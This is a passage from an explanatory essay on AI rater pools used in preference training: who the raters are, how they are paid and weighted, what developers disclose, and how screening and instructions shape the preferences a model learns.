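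Gilens and Page and their critics can both be right about their own numbers. Since the two groups usually agree, middle-income Americans get most of what affluent Americans get, whoever is in control. But if the affluent are in control, middle-income Americans have no say when affluent preferences change. The critics mostly describe how often middle-income Americans get the policies they want, while Gilens and Page ask whose preferences determine policy. Only cases where the two groups disagree can answer that question, and these are few and cover an odd selection of issues.

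Both sides also depend on what pollsters asked. If affluent people or interest groups keep an idea from becoming a serious proposal, pollsters may never ask about it, and that success won't appear in the data. The studies could therefore understate unequal influence.

European researchers have since applied similar methods in countries where private money matters less in politics. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer (2021), in *Not Just Money*, found that German policy from 1980 to 2013 followed the preferences of better-off citizens more closely than those of poorer ones. Schakel (2021), in *Unequal Policy Responsiveness in the Netherlands*, found a similar pattern in Dutch policy. If these results are right, large campaign donations can't be the only cause of the gap. Other possible causes are that poorer people vote less in many countries and that few members of parliament have held a working-class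 job.

*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) compares opinion with policy across many countries, and the gap looks smaller there. The European studies have the same basic problem as the American ones, because income groups in Europe also agree about most things. The evidence that policy favours the rich over the poor seems fairly strong, but the size of the advantage is uncertain, and the case for a large gap between the rich and the middle class is weak.

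These findings can be consistent with the large effects of suffrage, because the two kinds of study concern different decisions. Most of the survey questions are about national laws that either pass or fail, so one side has to lose. Southern school money and Brazilian health budgets could be divided, so politicians could give new voters a larger share without opposing everyone else. A vote may therefore do more for a poor district that needs a clinic than for a poor person who wants a different national tax system.

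## Who rates AI outputs, and what are they paid?

AI developers usually pay the people whose judgments they train on, so a rater pool is more like a workforce than an electorate, and its makeup depends partly on who wants the work.

### InstructGPT's contractors

The best-known early pool of raters worked on InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The reward model learned from rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 per contractor.

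OpenAI sent the contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, nobody was over 64, and about 90% had a degree.

These percentages describe very few people, since each 22% figure represents four respondents and the 17% figure represents three. One more respondent in any category would raise its share by about five points. The missing answers matter even more, because about 22 of the 40 contractors never gave a nationality. Americans could have made up anywhere from about 8% of the pool, if none of those contractors were American, to about 63%, if all of them were. The survey shows that the pool was young, educated and international, but it is a poor basis for calculating a representation ratio.

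It also can't show anyone's weight. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could match the answers to the amount of work each person did.

OpenAI kept the team small so that Ouyang and colleagues could stay in close contact with contractors who were doing the task full-time. The researchers answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. They also note that OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. Instead, it asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about, and used their answers as one of several selection criteria. The researchers state that the resulting group did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

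A developer can train 40 raters thoroughly and talk through hard cases with them, which is much more difficult with 4,000. But 40 people can't represent a country, let alone the world, however carefully the developer selects them.

### Four pools compared

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also published details of its early raters, which Chalkidis (2025) summarises in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of AI companies' documentation. Anthropic mostly hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later added people from Upwork. About 68% of the raters were White, more than 70% had a degree, and the numbers of men and women were almost equal.

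Researchers have since built two rater pools that were meant to be more diverse. The first is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Most people on Prolific live in a few Western countries, so the researchers ran 33 separate national studies with quotas to stop those countries from dominating. In Britain and the United States they also tried to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The participants were born in 75 countries, but all of them spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues say the sample still skews White, Western and educated.

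Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), contains 233,319 comparisons collected from 3,603 people in five countries during 2025. In each comparison, a rater picked a favourite from four responses. About two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English.

| Pool | Raters | Nationality or residence | Age | Education | Pay |
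|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (19 survey replies) | About 40 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 74% under 35 | 89% had a degree | 89% called it fair |
| Anthropic's early raters | 115 | All in the United States | About 80% aged 45 or younger | Over 70% had a degree | – |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Near the census in the UK and US samples | Skewed towards the educated | £9 an hour |
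| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 33% India, 20% Brazil, 19% United States, 15% Italy, 14% France | 56% under 35 | 78% had finished post-secondary education | $28–90 an hour |

The figure of 115 for Anthropic comes from Zhang and colleagues. Chalkidis puts the early pools at 30 to 40 people, so the demographic figures may describe only a core group.

Education is the most consistent skew in rater pools. In Community Alignment, 77% of the American raters had finished post-secondary education. Pew's figures for 2024 imply that about 34% of eligible American voters were college graduates. If the two categories are roughly equivalent, graduates' share of the raters was about 2.3 times their share of eligible voters, while everyone else's was about 0.34 times theirs. The average graduate therefore had between six and seven times the weight of the average non-graduate. In the three national elections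 from 2020 to 2024, the average graduate cast about 1.4 times as many ballots as the average non-graduate.

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving the company that recruited the raters target shares for age, gender, ethnicity and education. The company could usually invite suitable people, but too few of them did the work. All the instructions were in English, and raters had to explain some of their choices in English so that staff could check them. This probably excluded many less educated people in Brazil, France, India and Italy. Raters over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help over live video calls.

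The figures above include a second round of recruitment that targeted the missing groups. Zhang and colleagues also selected a subset of 2,215 people that comes close to their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance it on education, and the share of American raters who had finished post-secondary education barely changed. They warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

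How well the raters represent older people depends on the reference population. People aged 55 and over made up 12% of the American raters but about 38% of American adults, a ratio of roughly 0.3. In the balanced subset their share rises to 18%, which still gives a ratio below 0.5. That subset was balanced to match the age mix of people who use generative AI, who are younger than the population as a whole. Older people who never use a chatbot may still deal with an insurer or a hospital that relies on one.

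The ratios vary more between countries. India supplied a third of the raters but has about two thirds of the five countries' combined population, so its ratio is about 0.5. Italy's is about 5. The average Italian had around 11 times the weight of the average Indian, and people in every other country had none. Meta published the number of raters per country, so anyone who uses the data can correct for it, but they cannot correct for the absence of raters from countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia.

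Political views are harder to assess because many raters didn't give any. Among the Italian raters, 27% called themselves left-leaning and 9% right-leaning, although Italians had elected a right-wing government in 2022. In Brazil, 36% called themselves left-leaning and 20% right-leaning, while in India the split was almost even. Zhang and colleagues recorded political orientation but did not try to balance it.

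The creators of the research datasets PRISM and Community Alignment worked hard on diversity, so their rater pools are probably more diverse than those behind commercial models. Chalkidis makes a related point about HelpSteer, the preference data released by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Nobody outside the leading AI developers can tell how closely public datasets resemble the ones those companies use.

### How pay selects people

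People tend to take rating work when it pays better than their alternatives. A rate of $3 an hour attracts almost nobody in Chicago but can attract many applicants where wages are low. A developer that offers that rate will get raters from poorer countries without deciding to exclude Americans.

The same rate can attract different kinds of people in different countries. PRISM paid £9 an hour, less than the British minimum wage for most adult employees, which was then £10.42 but did not apply to research participants. In Britain, that rate would appeal mainly to people with spare time or few better options. In a country where £9 is several times the usual hourly wage, it could attract graduates with good English and a reliable internet connection. A quota for each country sets the number of participants but does not correct for these differences in who signs up within each country.

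Low pay also increases the number of comparisons that a budget can buy. Suppose a developer spends $50,000 on raters who earn $2 an hour and another $50,000 on raters who earn $50 an hour, and everyone completes 20 comparisons an hour. The first group supplies 500,000 comparisons and the second supplies 20,000, so the low-paid raters have 96% of the weight for half the money. In a consumer market, by contrast, a person with less money has less weight.

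That arithmetic holds only if the raters receive everything the developer pays, and often they don't. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling text for OpenAI, while their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, was due to receive $12.50 an hour under its contracts.

The Kenyan workers read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a tool to detect such material. Their labels helped determine what the filter would catch, but they weren't choosing between chatbot answers, so this isn't evidence that low-paid Kenyans had a large weight in ChatGPT's reward model. Chalkidis cites this investigation and later ones as evidence that companies outsource much of their data work to poorer countries but hardly mention it in their technical reports. In *Reflections and New Directions for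 Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Ziems, Zhao and colleagues describe data workers in general as undervalued and poorly protected.

High pay also affects who becomes a rater. A lawyer who earns $100 an hour is unlikely to rank chatbot answers for £9. As models have improved, developers have needed people who can spot a subtle error in a contract, a proof or a diagnosis, and companies such as Surge AI and Mercor have grown by supplying them. Mercor said in 2025 that its contractors earned about $85 an hour on average. For Community Alignment, the recruiting company set rates by country and education level, from $28 to $90 an hour.

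The case for paying experts is strong when an answer can be right or wrong. If two responses recommend different doses of a drug, a pharmacist's judgment should count for more than a random adult's, and giving everyone equal weight would make the model worse for everyone. The case is much weaker when a user asks how to comfort a grieving friend, because pharmacists and lawyers have no special authority on that.

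In practice, judgments of accuracy and style are hard to separate. An expert who compares two medical answers also reacts to their length, warmth and bluntness, and the comparison records only which answer won. A reward model trained on comparisons by well-paid professionals may therefore learn their taste in tone along with their medical knowledge. A developer could limit this by asking experts to judge accuracy and a broader group to judge style.

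### Could working conditions change the labels?

Pay and recruitment determine who rates. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that working conditions could also affect what raters prefer. A rater who has spent weeks under pressure, or reading distressing material, might start to favour different answers, such as ones that offer immediate emotional reassurance. They have not yet tested this hypothesis.

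In place of the single stable score that the Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the score depend on the rater's state at the time. The reward model then learns from an average over states:

recorded preference for A = sum over states of (share of comparisons made in that state × preference for A in that state)

Suppose calm raters choose a reassuring answer over a plain one half the time, and strain adds one point to the reassuring answer's score, which raises its chance of being chosen to 73%. If raters make 40% of their comparisons under strain, the reassuring answer wins about 59% of the time, and the reward model scores it about 0.37 points higher than the plain one. Collecting ten times as many comparisons under the same conditions won't remove this gap. It would disappear only if strain pushed raters in opposite directions equally often, so that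 the effects cancelled out.

Checking whether raters agree with each other might not reveal the problem either, because people who work for the same company under the same quotas could all shift in the same direction and still agree.

The evidence that any such shift happens is weak. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is less about people who rank answers. Those people could also experience strain if they rotate into moderation or labelling work, or if ranking itself exposes them to upsetting conversations. But an exhausted person can still recognise the better of two recipes, so the effect seems most plausible for emotional or otherwise borderline conversations. Its size is unknown.

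Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions to test the idea and a plan for a pilot study. Some of the tests need data that only companies hold. Public datasets usually show which answer won and sometimes when, but rarely how long the rater had been working or what they had read earlier that day.

### Weight by number of comparisons

Because a rater's weight grows with the number of comparisons they complete, even a perfectly balanced list of raters can produce a lopsided dataset.

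In a hypothetical pool of 100 raters, 10 work full-time and complete 500 comparisons each, while the other 90 complete 25 each. A full-time rater therefore counts 20 times as much as an occasional one.

| Raters | Share of the pool | Comparisons | Share of the weight | Ratio, measured against the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 full-time | 10% | 5,000 | 69% | 6.9 |
| 90 occasional | 90% | 2,250 | 31% | 0.34 |

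If eight of the full-time raters are under 35, that age group supplies at least 55% of the comparisons, whatever the ages of the other 92 raters. The raters who do the most work probably need the income or have few other demands on their time. A parent with a job and two small children might pass every test but contribute very little.

Rater pools vary a lot in how evenly the work is spread among raters. PRISM asked each participant for six conversations, and the median participant made 19 comparisons, so participants have fairly even weights. In Community Alignment, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, almost ten times as many. The balanced subset doesn't fix this, because Zhang and colleagues selected it by counting people rather than comparisons. If the men in it did twice as much work as the women, they would supply about 70% of the comparisons despite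 being only slightly over half of the group.

Anthropic's published dataset contains about 169,000 comparisons. If 115 people produced them, the average is nearly 1,500 each. But the data don't identify individual raters, so nobody can use them to check whether a few people made most of the comparisons. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic selected raters partly for being the "most prolific", which would concentrate influence in even fewer people.

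The training objective also affects how much each ranking counts. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons and a ranking of four gives six, so a simple average over comparisons would give the longer ranking six times the weight. OpenAI instead divided by the number of comparisons from each prompt, so that every ranking counted about equally. It grouped the comparisons by prompt to keep the reward model from memorising its training data, not to be fair to raters, and a contractor who ranked twice as many prompts still had twice the weight.

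Most of these datasets also have only one rater per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues say they did this for InstructGPT because of cost. When only one person rates a prompt, other raters can counteract an unusual judgment only through their answers to similar prompts. Community Alignment is an exception, with at least ten people judging each of 2,582 prompts.

### What developers disclose now

Nearly all the public information about commercial rater pools dates from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis searched the documentation of six model families from five companies, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025, for answers to ten questions, including how each company hires, selects and prepares its raters.

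| Models | What the company disclosed about its raters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Numbers, recruitment and survey results for InstructGPT, then nothing further from GPT-4 onwards |
| Anthropic's Claude | Recruitment and demographics for the early pool, then only that it uses several data-work companies |
| Meta's Llama | Screening tests for Llama 2, but no numbers or demographics |
| Google's Gemini | That some projects consider diversity of gender, age and ethnicity |
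| Google's Gemma | Nothing |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Nothing |

The lack of detail matters more as the datasets grow. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, several times as many as Anthropic had published a year earlier. It didn't say how many people made them. If each rater made 1,000 comparisons, Meta would have needed about 1,400 raters, but if each made 10,000, it would have needed only about 140.

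The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. This suggests a wider decline in disclosure, but the researchers changed some questions between editions, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The scores also cover many subjects besides raters.

Chalkidis offers several explanations for the silence. Companies may want to protect a competitive advantage. They now focus their reports on reasoning and other new abilities, and may have little new to report about collecting comparisons. They also rely more on judgments from AI models, so human raters may matter less. Chalkidis still finds the silence troubling because it hides the people whose work made these products possible.

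Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to withhold raters' comparisons, which are expensive to collect and useful to rivals, but a weaker reason to withhold a summary of who made them. A table showing each group's share of the comparisons, by country, age and education, would identify nobody and reveal little about how the model works. Meta published more than that for Community Alignment, including how many conversations individual raters completed, but has released no such table for the raters behind Llama.

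## Do raters express their own preferences or the company's?

Buyers and voters choose for their own reasons, but a rater's job is often to apply someone else's standard. A full list of the raters would therefore show whose preferences a model learned only if they picked the answers they liked themselves. If a company tells its raters to favour short answers and they comply, the model will learn to give short answers even if the raters prefer long ones.

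### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters could have, and argues that developers rarely say which one they intend.

Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. Because a rater's only task is to predict what a designer would say, a designer who disagrees can overrule the rater.

Under *evidence*, a rater's judgment gives the designers a reason to change their minds about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people find a joke offensive.

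Under *authority*, the raters' choice counts because they act as representatives of the public, and the developer should follow their decision even if it thinks they are wrong. A single contractor doesn't have this authority. Coyne argues that a group can gain it if the developer chooses the group at random or makes it representative, and agrees to let it decide.

The roles call for different pools and different handling of the results:

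| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check the work | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to agree with the designers | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare raters with the designers, or with each other | Treat it as noise and keep one answer |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree with each other | Usually keep one answer |
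| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid tests of agreement | Record the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid tests of agreement | Settle it fairly, perhaps by majority rule |

Suppose six out of ten raters call a joke offensive. If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgment, four of them have probably made a mistake. If their answers are evidence of what a community thinks, the 60% is the finding, and labeling the joke simply "offensive" discards information the developer paid for. If the raters have the authority to decide the question themselves, their answers count as votes on it.

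Raters can supply evidence about a community without belonging to it. *CommunityBench* (2026), a test of how well models reflect the outlook of online communities, asked three annotators to set aside personal bias and judge answers against a written profile of each community. The annotators' own backgrounds should matter little if the profiles are accurate and they read them well.

Some of these roles can't coexist. If a developer picks raters for agreeing with the designers, and overrules them when they don't, the raters lack the independence that would give them any authority. Raters can more easily provide evidence and hold authority at the same time, as juries do. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because a court chose the jurors at random.

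One objection to the authority role is that raters answer to the company that hires them. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. The comparison seems fair in principle, but an agency is usually backed by law, while a company can end a rater's contract at any time. Unless the company publicly commits to following the results, a pool with "authority" is hard to distinguish from a focus group.

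### Whom InstructGPT was aligned to

OpenAI's researchers were unusually frank about whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name the contractors who compared the outputs, the customers who sent in the prompts, and themselves, since they wrote the instructions. They say their own preferences stand in for those of OpenAI as a whole. Coyne treats InstructGPT as a clear case of extension.

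The researchers' influence began with hiring. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' answers matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and a 6 for writing, though the researchers applied them flexibly.

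The instructions set out how contractors should trade one goal against another. Helpfulness to the user came first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness came first for most tasks in the final evaluations. A contractor could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at different stages without changing their mind.

At least one of the researchers' preferences probably reached the model in a form they didn't want. They had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedges so much. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

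But the instructions also left much to the contractors' judgment. In borderline cases, contractors were supposed to ask which output they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them, which is a question about their own taste. Coyne points out that an instruction to reward "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs doesn't specify whose idea of harm to use. One rater may guess at company policy while another follows their conscience, and the reward model learns from a mixture of the two, which Coyne calls *fragmentation*.

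Customers had a large say in which questions came up, but none in which answers the raters preferred. They supplied about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model, and contractors wrote the rest. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, so the customers leaned towards the company's social circle, though it capped each one at 200 prompts. If nobody on the waitlist asked about, say, Islamic inheritance law, hiring more Muslim raters would not have taught the model much about it.

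### What a 73% agreement rate means

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two people who flipped coins to choose between two answers would agree 50% of the time, so the contractors clearly had a good deal in common. The figure is less informative about where they differed. Leaving ties aside, both of these patterns produce about 73% agreement:

- On every comparison, 84% of raters prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other.
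- On 46% of comparisons everyone agrees, and on the other 54% raters split evenly.

A single reward model would serve most people reasonably well under the first pattern. Under the second, more than half of the labels depend on which rater got the prompt. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater, so the training data can't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

It is also unclear whether the screening made the contractors more alike. OpenAI hired a separate group from the same vendors without a screening test, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened group. This suggests that the screening did not produce the agreement among contractors, which is consistent with the test's design, since candidates had to match the researchers rather than each other.

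The 75% agreement cutoff was fairly demanding. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, though the task was different.

### How quality checks remove people who disagree

Developers need a way to catch raters who click at random. The simplest is a *gold-standard* test, in which raters answer questions that the designers have already answered. But a rater can get a low score by being careless or by honestly disagreeing with the designers.

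Suppose a quarter of the questions on a long test involve values people disagree about, and the designers share the majority's values. Suppose also that a careful rater makes accidental errors on 5% of all questions.

| Applicant | Matches on ordinary questions | Matches on divisive questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the designers' values | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Careful, holds the minority's values | 95% | 5% | 72.5% |
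| Shares the designers' values but guesses on half the questions | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

A strict cutoff of 75% rejects both applicants who disagree after careful thought and applicants who guess. If 30% of applicants hold the minority's values, that group's representation ratio, measured against all applicants, falls from 1 to almost zero. A demographic table might not reveal this, because the rejected dissenters could be the same age, sex and nationality as the people who replaced them.

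A company has good reason to drop raters who keep departing from its policy if it wants them to extend that policy. But if it claims to be learning what the public thinks, dropping them discards part of the answer, which Coyne calls *self-defeat*. Coyne also warns about projects whose public description doesn't match their design. A company could screen raters for agreement with its own staff and still say that it deferred to a representative group. It would then appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with people who had little control over it.

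Developers can design checks that catch carelessness and little else. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues gave raters some prompts where only one response was relevant. A request for a school science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and some text about booking a cruise. Nobody's sincere values would favour the recipe, so choosing it is good evidence of inattention. Raters who failed two or more of these checks during training were removed.

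*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) took a similar approach. Its hidden checks used posts that every earlier annotator, in every country studied, had labelled the same way, and the study dropped anyone who failed a check. This is safer than using the researchers' own opinions, but if the earlier group is small, a later annotator could fail a check by sincerely holding a view that no one in that group held. The study also capped each annotator at 5% of all the labels, which limited how much weight anyone could gain by labelling more posts.

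Annotators for *Identifying Distributional Perspective Differences from Colingual Groups* (2020) marked whether they personally agreed with statements on subjects such as marriage and terrorism. Every tenth statement was a check, and anyone who disagreed with one had their whole task rejected. This was harmless if the check statements were plain facts, but if any of them was a popular opinion, the rule removed people whose dissenting views the study was meant to record.

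### Asking raters for their own opinion

Community Alignment's instructions, nearly the opposite of InstructGPT's, told raters to rely on their own preferences and added, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." A rater who preferred long answers was therefore supposed to choose them.

Zhang and colleagues still removed more than 350 raters for failing quality checks. Besides using attention tests, they dropped raters if auditors repeatedly judged the written explanations of their choices to be poor. This standard probably penalises people who find it hard to explain themselves in writing, though it doesn't penalise any particular opinion.

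The available answers also limit which preferences raters can express. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who is offered an apple or a banana but wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Similarly, when a user writes about a loss, some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would like a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious rater's choice among them shows almost nothing about their religious preferences. The project therefore had a model write sets of replies meant to reflect different values.

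In Coyne's terms, Community Alignment comes closest to evidence about what communities prefer. Its raters were not a random sample, and Meta had not promised to follow their decisions, so they lacked the standing that authority requires. According to Coyne, Anthropic let raters in its early work interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and didn't remove them for disagreeing. It chose them mainly for the sophistication of their conversations with the model, which suits a search for good judgment better than a survey of the public.

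### Measuring how much is left to the rater

Most projects fall somewhere between a strict rulebook and a free choice. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure how much latitude annotators have in deciding which output is better. They call this latitude *alignment discretion* and compare it with a judge's discretion in applying the law. Judges usually have to give reasons, and higher courts can correct them, whereas a rater's click records no reason.

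The method starts with a list of principles, such as "avoid harm" and "refer to experts". For each pair of answers, a separate judge decides which one each principle favours, if either. Every pair then falls into one of these categories:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- *Conflict*: some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer.

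Raters have no legitimate discretion when the principles agree on which answer is better. When principles conflict, raters have to weigh them against each other, and when no principle favours either answer, they can choose for any reason or none. The researchers also measure how raters settle conflicts. If "be helpful" and "refer to experts" favour different answers in 100 pairs, and raters choose the more helpful answer in 70 of them, helpfulness scores 0.7 against referral. Combining these scores for every pair of principles gives a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games.

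Buyl and colleagues applied this to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's early dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of safety comparisons. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project on writing such rules with public input, and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. When there was a consensus among the principles, raters went against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Someone who followed the consensus 42% of the time and flipped a coin otherwise would go against it about as often as Anthropic's raters did.

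Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes them as cases of misreading or ignoring the principles. Both descriptions seem too harsh for these datasets. The researchers applied the 21 principles after the raters had finished, and Anthropic had told its raters to use their own intuitions, so they had no such text to misread. A "consensus" can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 favor neither answer. Some of the raters' apparent disagreement with the consensus may also be due to GPT-4o's errors. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but this is unsurprising because it had also decided what the consensus was.

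The results show that a written list of principles is a poor guide to what a model learns from a dataset. Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on the same comparisons, and the models went against the consensus in about 22% of cases for Anthropic's data and 13% for PKU-SafeRLHF. Much of the raters' behaviour therefore carried over to the models. Because the figures pool all raters, we can't tell whether people from different groups use their discretion differently.

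### When the makeup of the pool should matter

A group's share of the comparisons overstates its influence when instructions settle most of them. Suppose that a company's rules decide 80 of every 100 comparisons, and that nearly everyone would give the same answer on half of the other 20. Replacing one group of raters with another can then change at most 10 labels:

largest share of labels a new pool can change = share that the instructions leave open × share of those on which the groups differ

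This assumes raters follow the rules. When there are no rules, as in Community Alignment, the limit depends only on how much people differ.

Contractors marked 7.7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model as asking for opinionated content, 6.9% as involving sensitive content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment. These categories can overlap. People can also disagree about the length or tone of any answer, so the figures don't set an upper limit on disagreement. But they suggest that demographic differences in values would have been directly relevant to a fairly small part of the work. That part presumably includes many of the questions where users would care most about who trained the model.

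Coyne recommends splitting the work by subject, with a separate process for each. Designers can reasonably decide a model's style, since it is their product, and experts should check its facts. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so raters should reflect that community. For political controversies, Coyne favours having a representative group decide questions such as whether a model should take a side or decline to answer, with the company bound by the group's decision. Separate processes cost more, and somebody still has to decide how much each one counts in the final model.

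This division would require companies to state what their rules leave open, and few do. Chalkidis found that all the developers in his survey aim for helpful, harmless and truthful models, but they rarely state which goal takes priority when these conflict. If the instructions don't specify a priority, the raters decide, whether or not anyone intended them to.

Even where demographics matter, a representation ratio of 1 suits a pool that stands in for the public's views, but it isn't always the right target. A developer trying to find out what could hurt people needs raters who would recognise the harm, and a proportional pool of 100 would include only one member of a group that makes up 1% of the population. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority, raters from that minority should perhaps count for more. If ten of the 100 raters came from the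 1% group, its ratio would be 10, which could be sensible for that one task.

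## Does a different rater pool produce a different model?

A different rater pool can change a model only if the new raters judge outputs differently and training carries that difference into the model's behaviour. Many studies have tested whether groups judge outputs differently, but far fewer have tested the effect on a model, because that requires training copies of the same model on different people's ratings.

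Even a real difference between groups may have little effect, because a change of pool usually replaces only some of the raters:

change in the pool's preference = change in a group's share of the comparisons × gap between that group and the other raters

Suppose women choose a gentle answer over a blunt one 60% of the time and men do so 50% of the time. If women's share of the comparisons rises from 50% to 70%, the gentle answer wins 57% of comparisons instead of 55%. Fine-tuning can magnify this small shift.

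### Which traits divide raters most?

In the HUMAINE study, age divided raters more than politics or ethnicity did (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). All three researchers work for Prolific, the recruitment platform that PRISM used, and Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that demographics matter. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant picked a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, participants chose an overall winner or declared a tie.

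On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the older group in both countries.

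Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart, so a tiny change in score could move a model several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so an age gap could partly reflect what people of different ages talk about.

Still, an age gap matters because rater pools include few older people. The pools are also skewed by education, which HUMAINE did not cover.

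Kirk and colleagues found differences between regions in PRISM, where participants rated answers from 21 models on a sliding scale. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants from Asia and another rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The American and British samples made up at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, leaving at most 900 for the rest of the world. The leading model also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people drawn from the whole pool.

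Differences in topic do not seem to explain all the disagreement in PRISM. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked almost the same question, whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences still differed when they asked the same thing.

The researchers also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. A panel of 100 people picked the model it rated highest on average, and they then looked at how other participants had rated that model. All-male American panels tended to choose models that suited the American sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels. All-white panels chose models that did slightly better with the sample as a whole but worse with people who weren't white.

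No choice of panel could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model among Americans was the favourite of only 45% of those who saw it beside three others, compared with 25% by chance. But these panels chose between finished models. Training on a group's ratings can produce behaviour that no existing model has, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about training.

### Judgments of safety

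HUMAINE reveals little about safety, because participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used 350 harder conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They had 123 American raters judge every conversation, then dropped 19 for poor work, leaving 104. Since everyone judged the same conversations, differences in topic cannot explain differences between groups of raters.

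Some racial groups agreed among themselves more than others, but which group agreed most depends on the measure. Latine raters scored highest on a measure that corrects for chance, while White raters scored highest on the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. The measures can differ because people who nearly always give the same answer often match by chance. If two raters each call a random 90% of conversations safe, they will match 82% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement is zero.

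Only 22 Latine and 25 White raters remained, so a few unusual people could have affected these results. Agreement within groups also doesn't show how far apart the groups are, because two groups with the same level of internal agreement can give opposite answers.

### Evidence that groups barely differ

In a study with 550 raters, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that choices hardly varied by nationality, age or gender. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* uses 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, a manager who is frightened of layoffs must decide whether to admit it to the team. Ten people judged each dilemma, and for each group the researchers calculated how often its members chose the action that expressed a given trait:

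| Trait | England | United States | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
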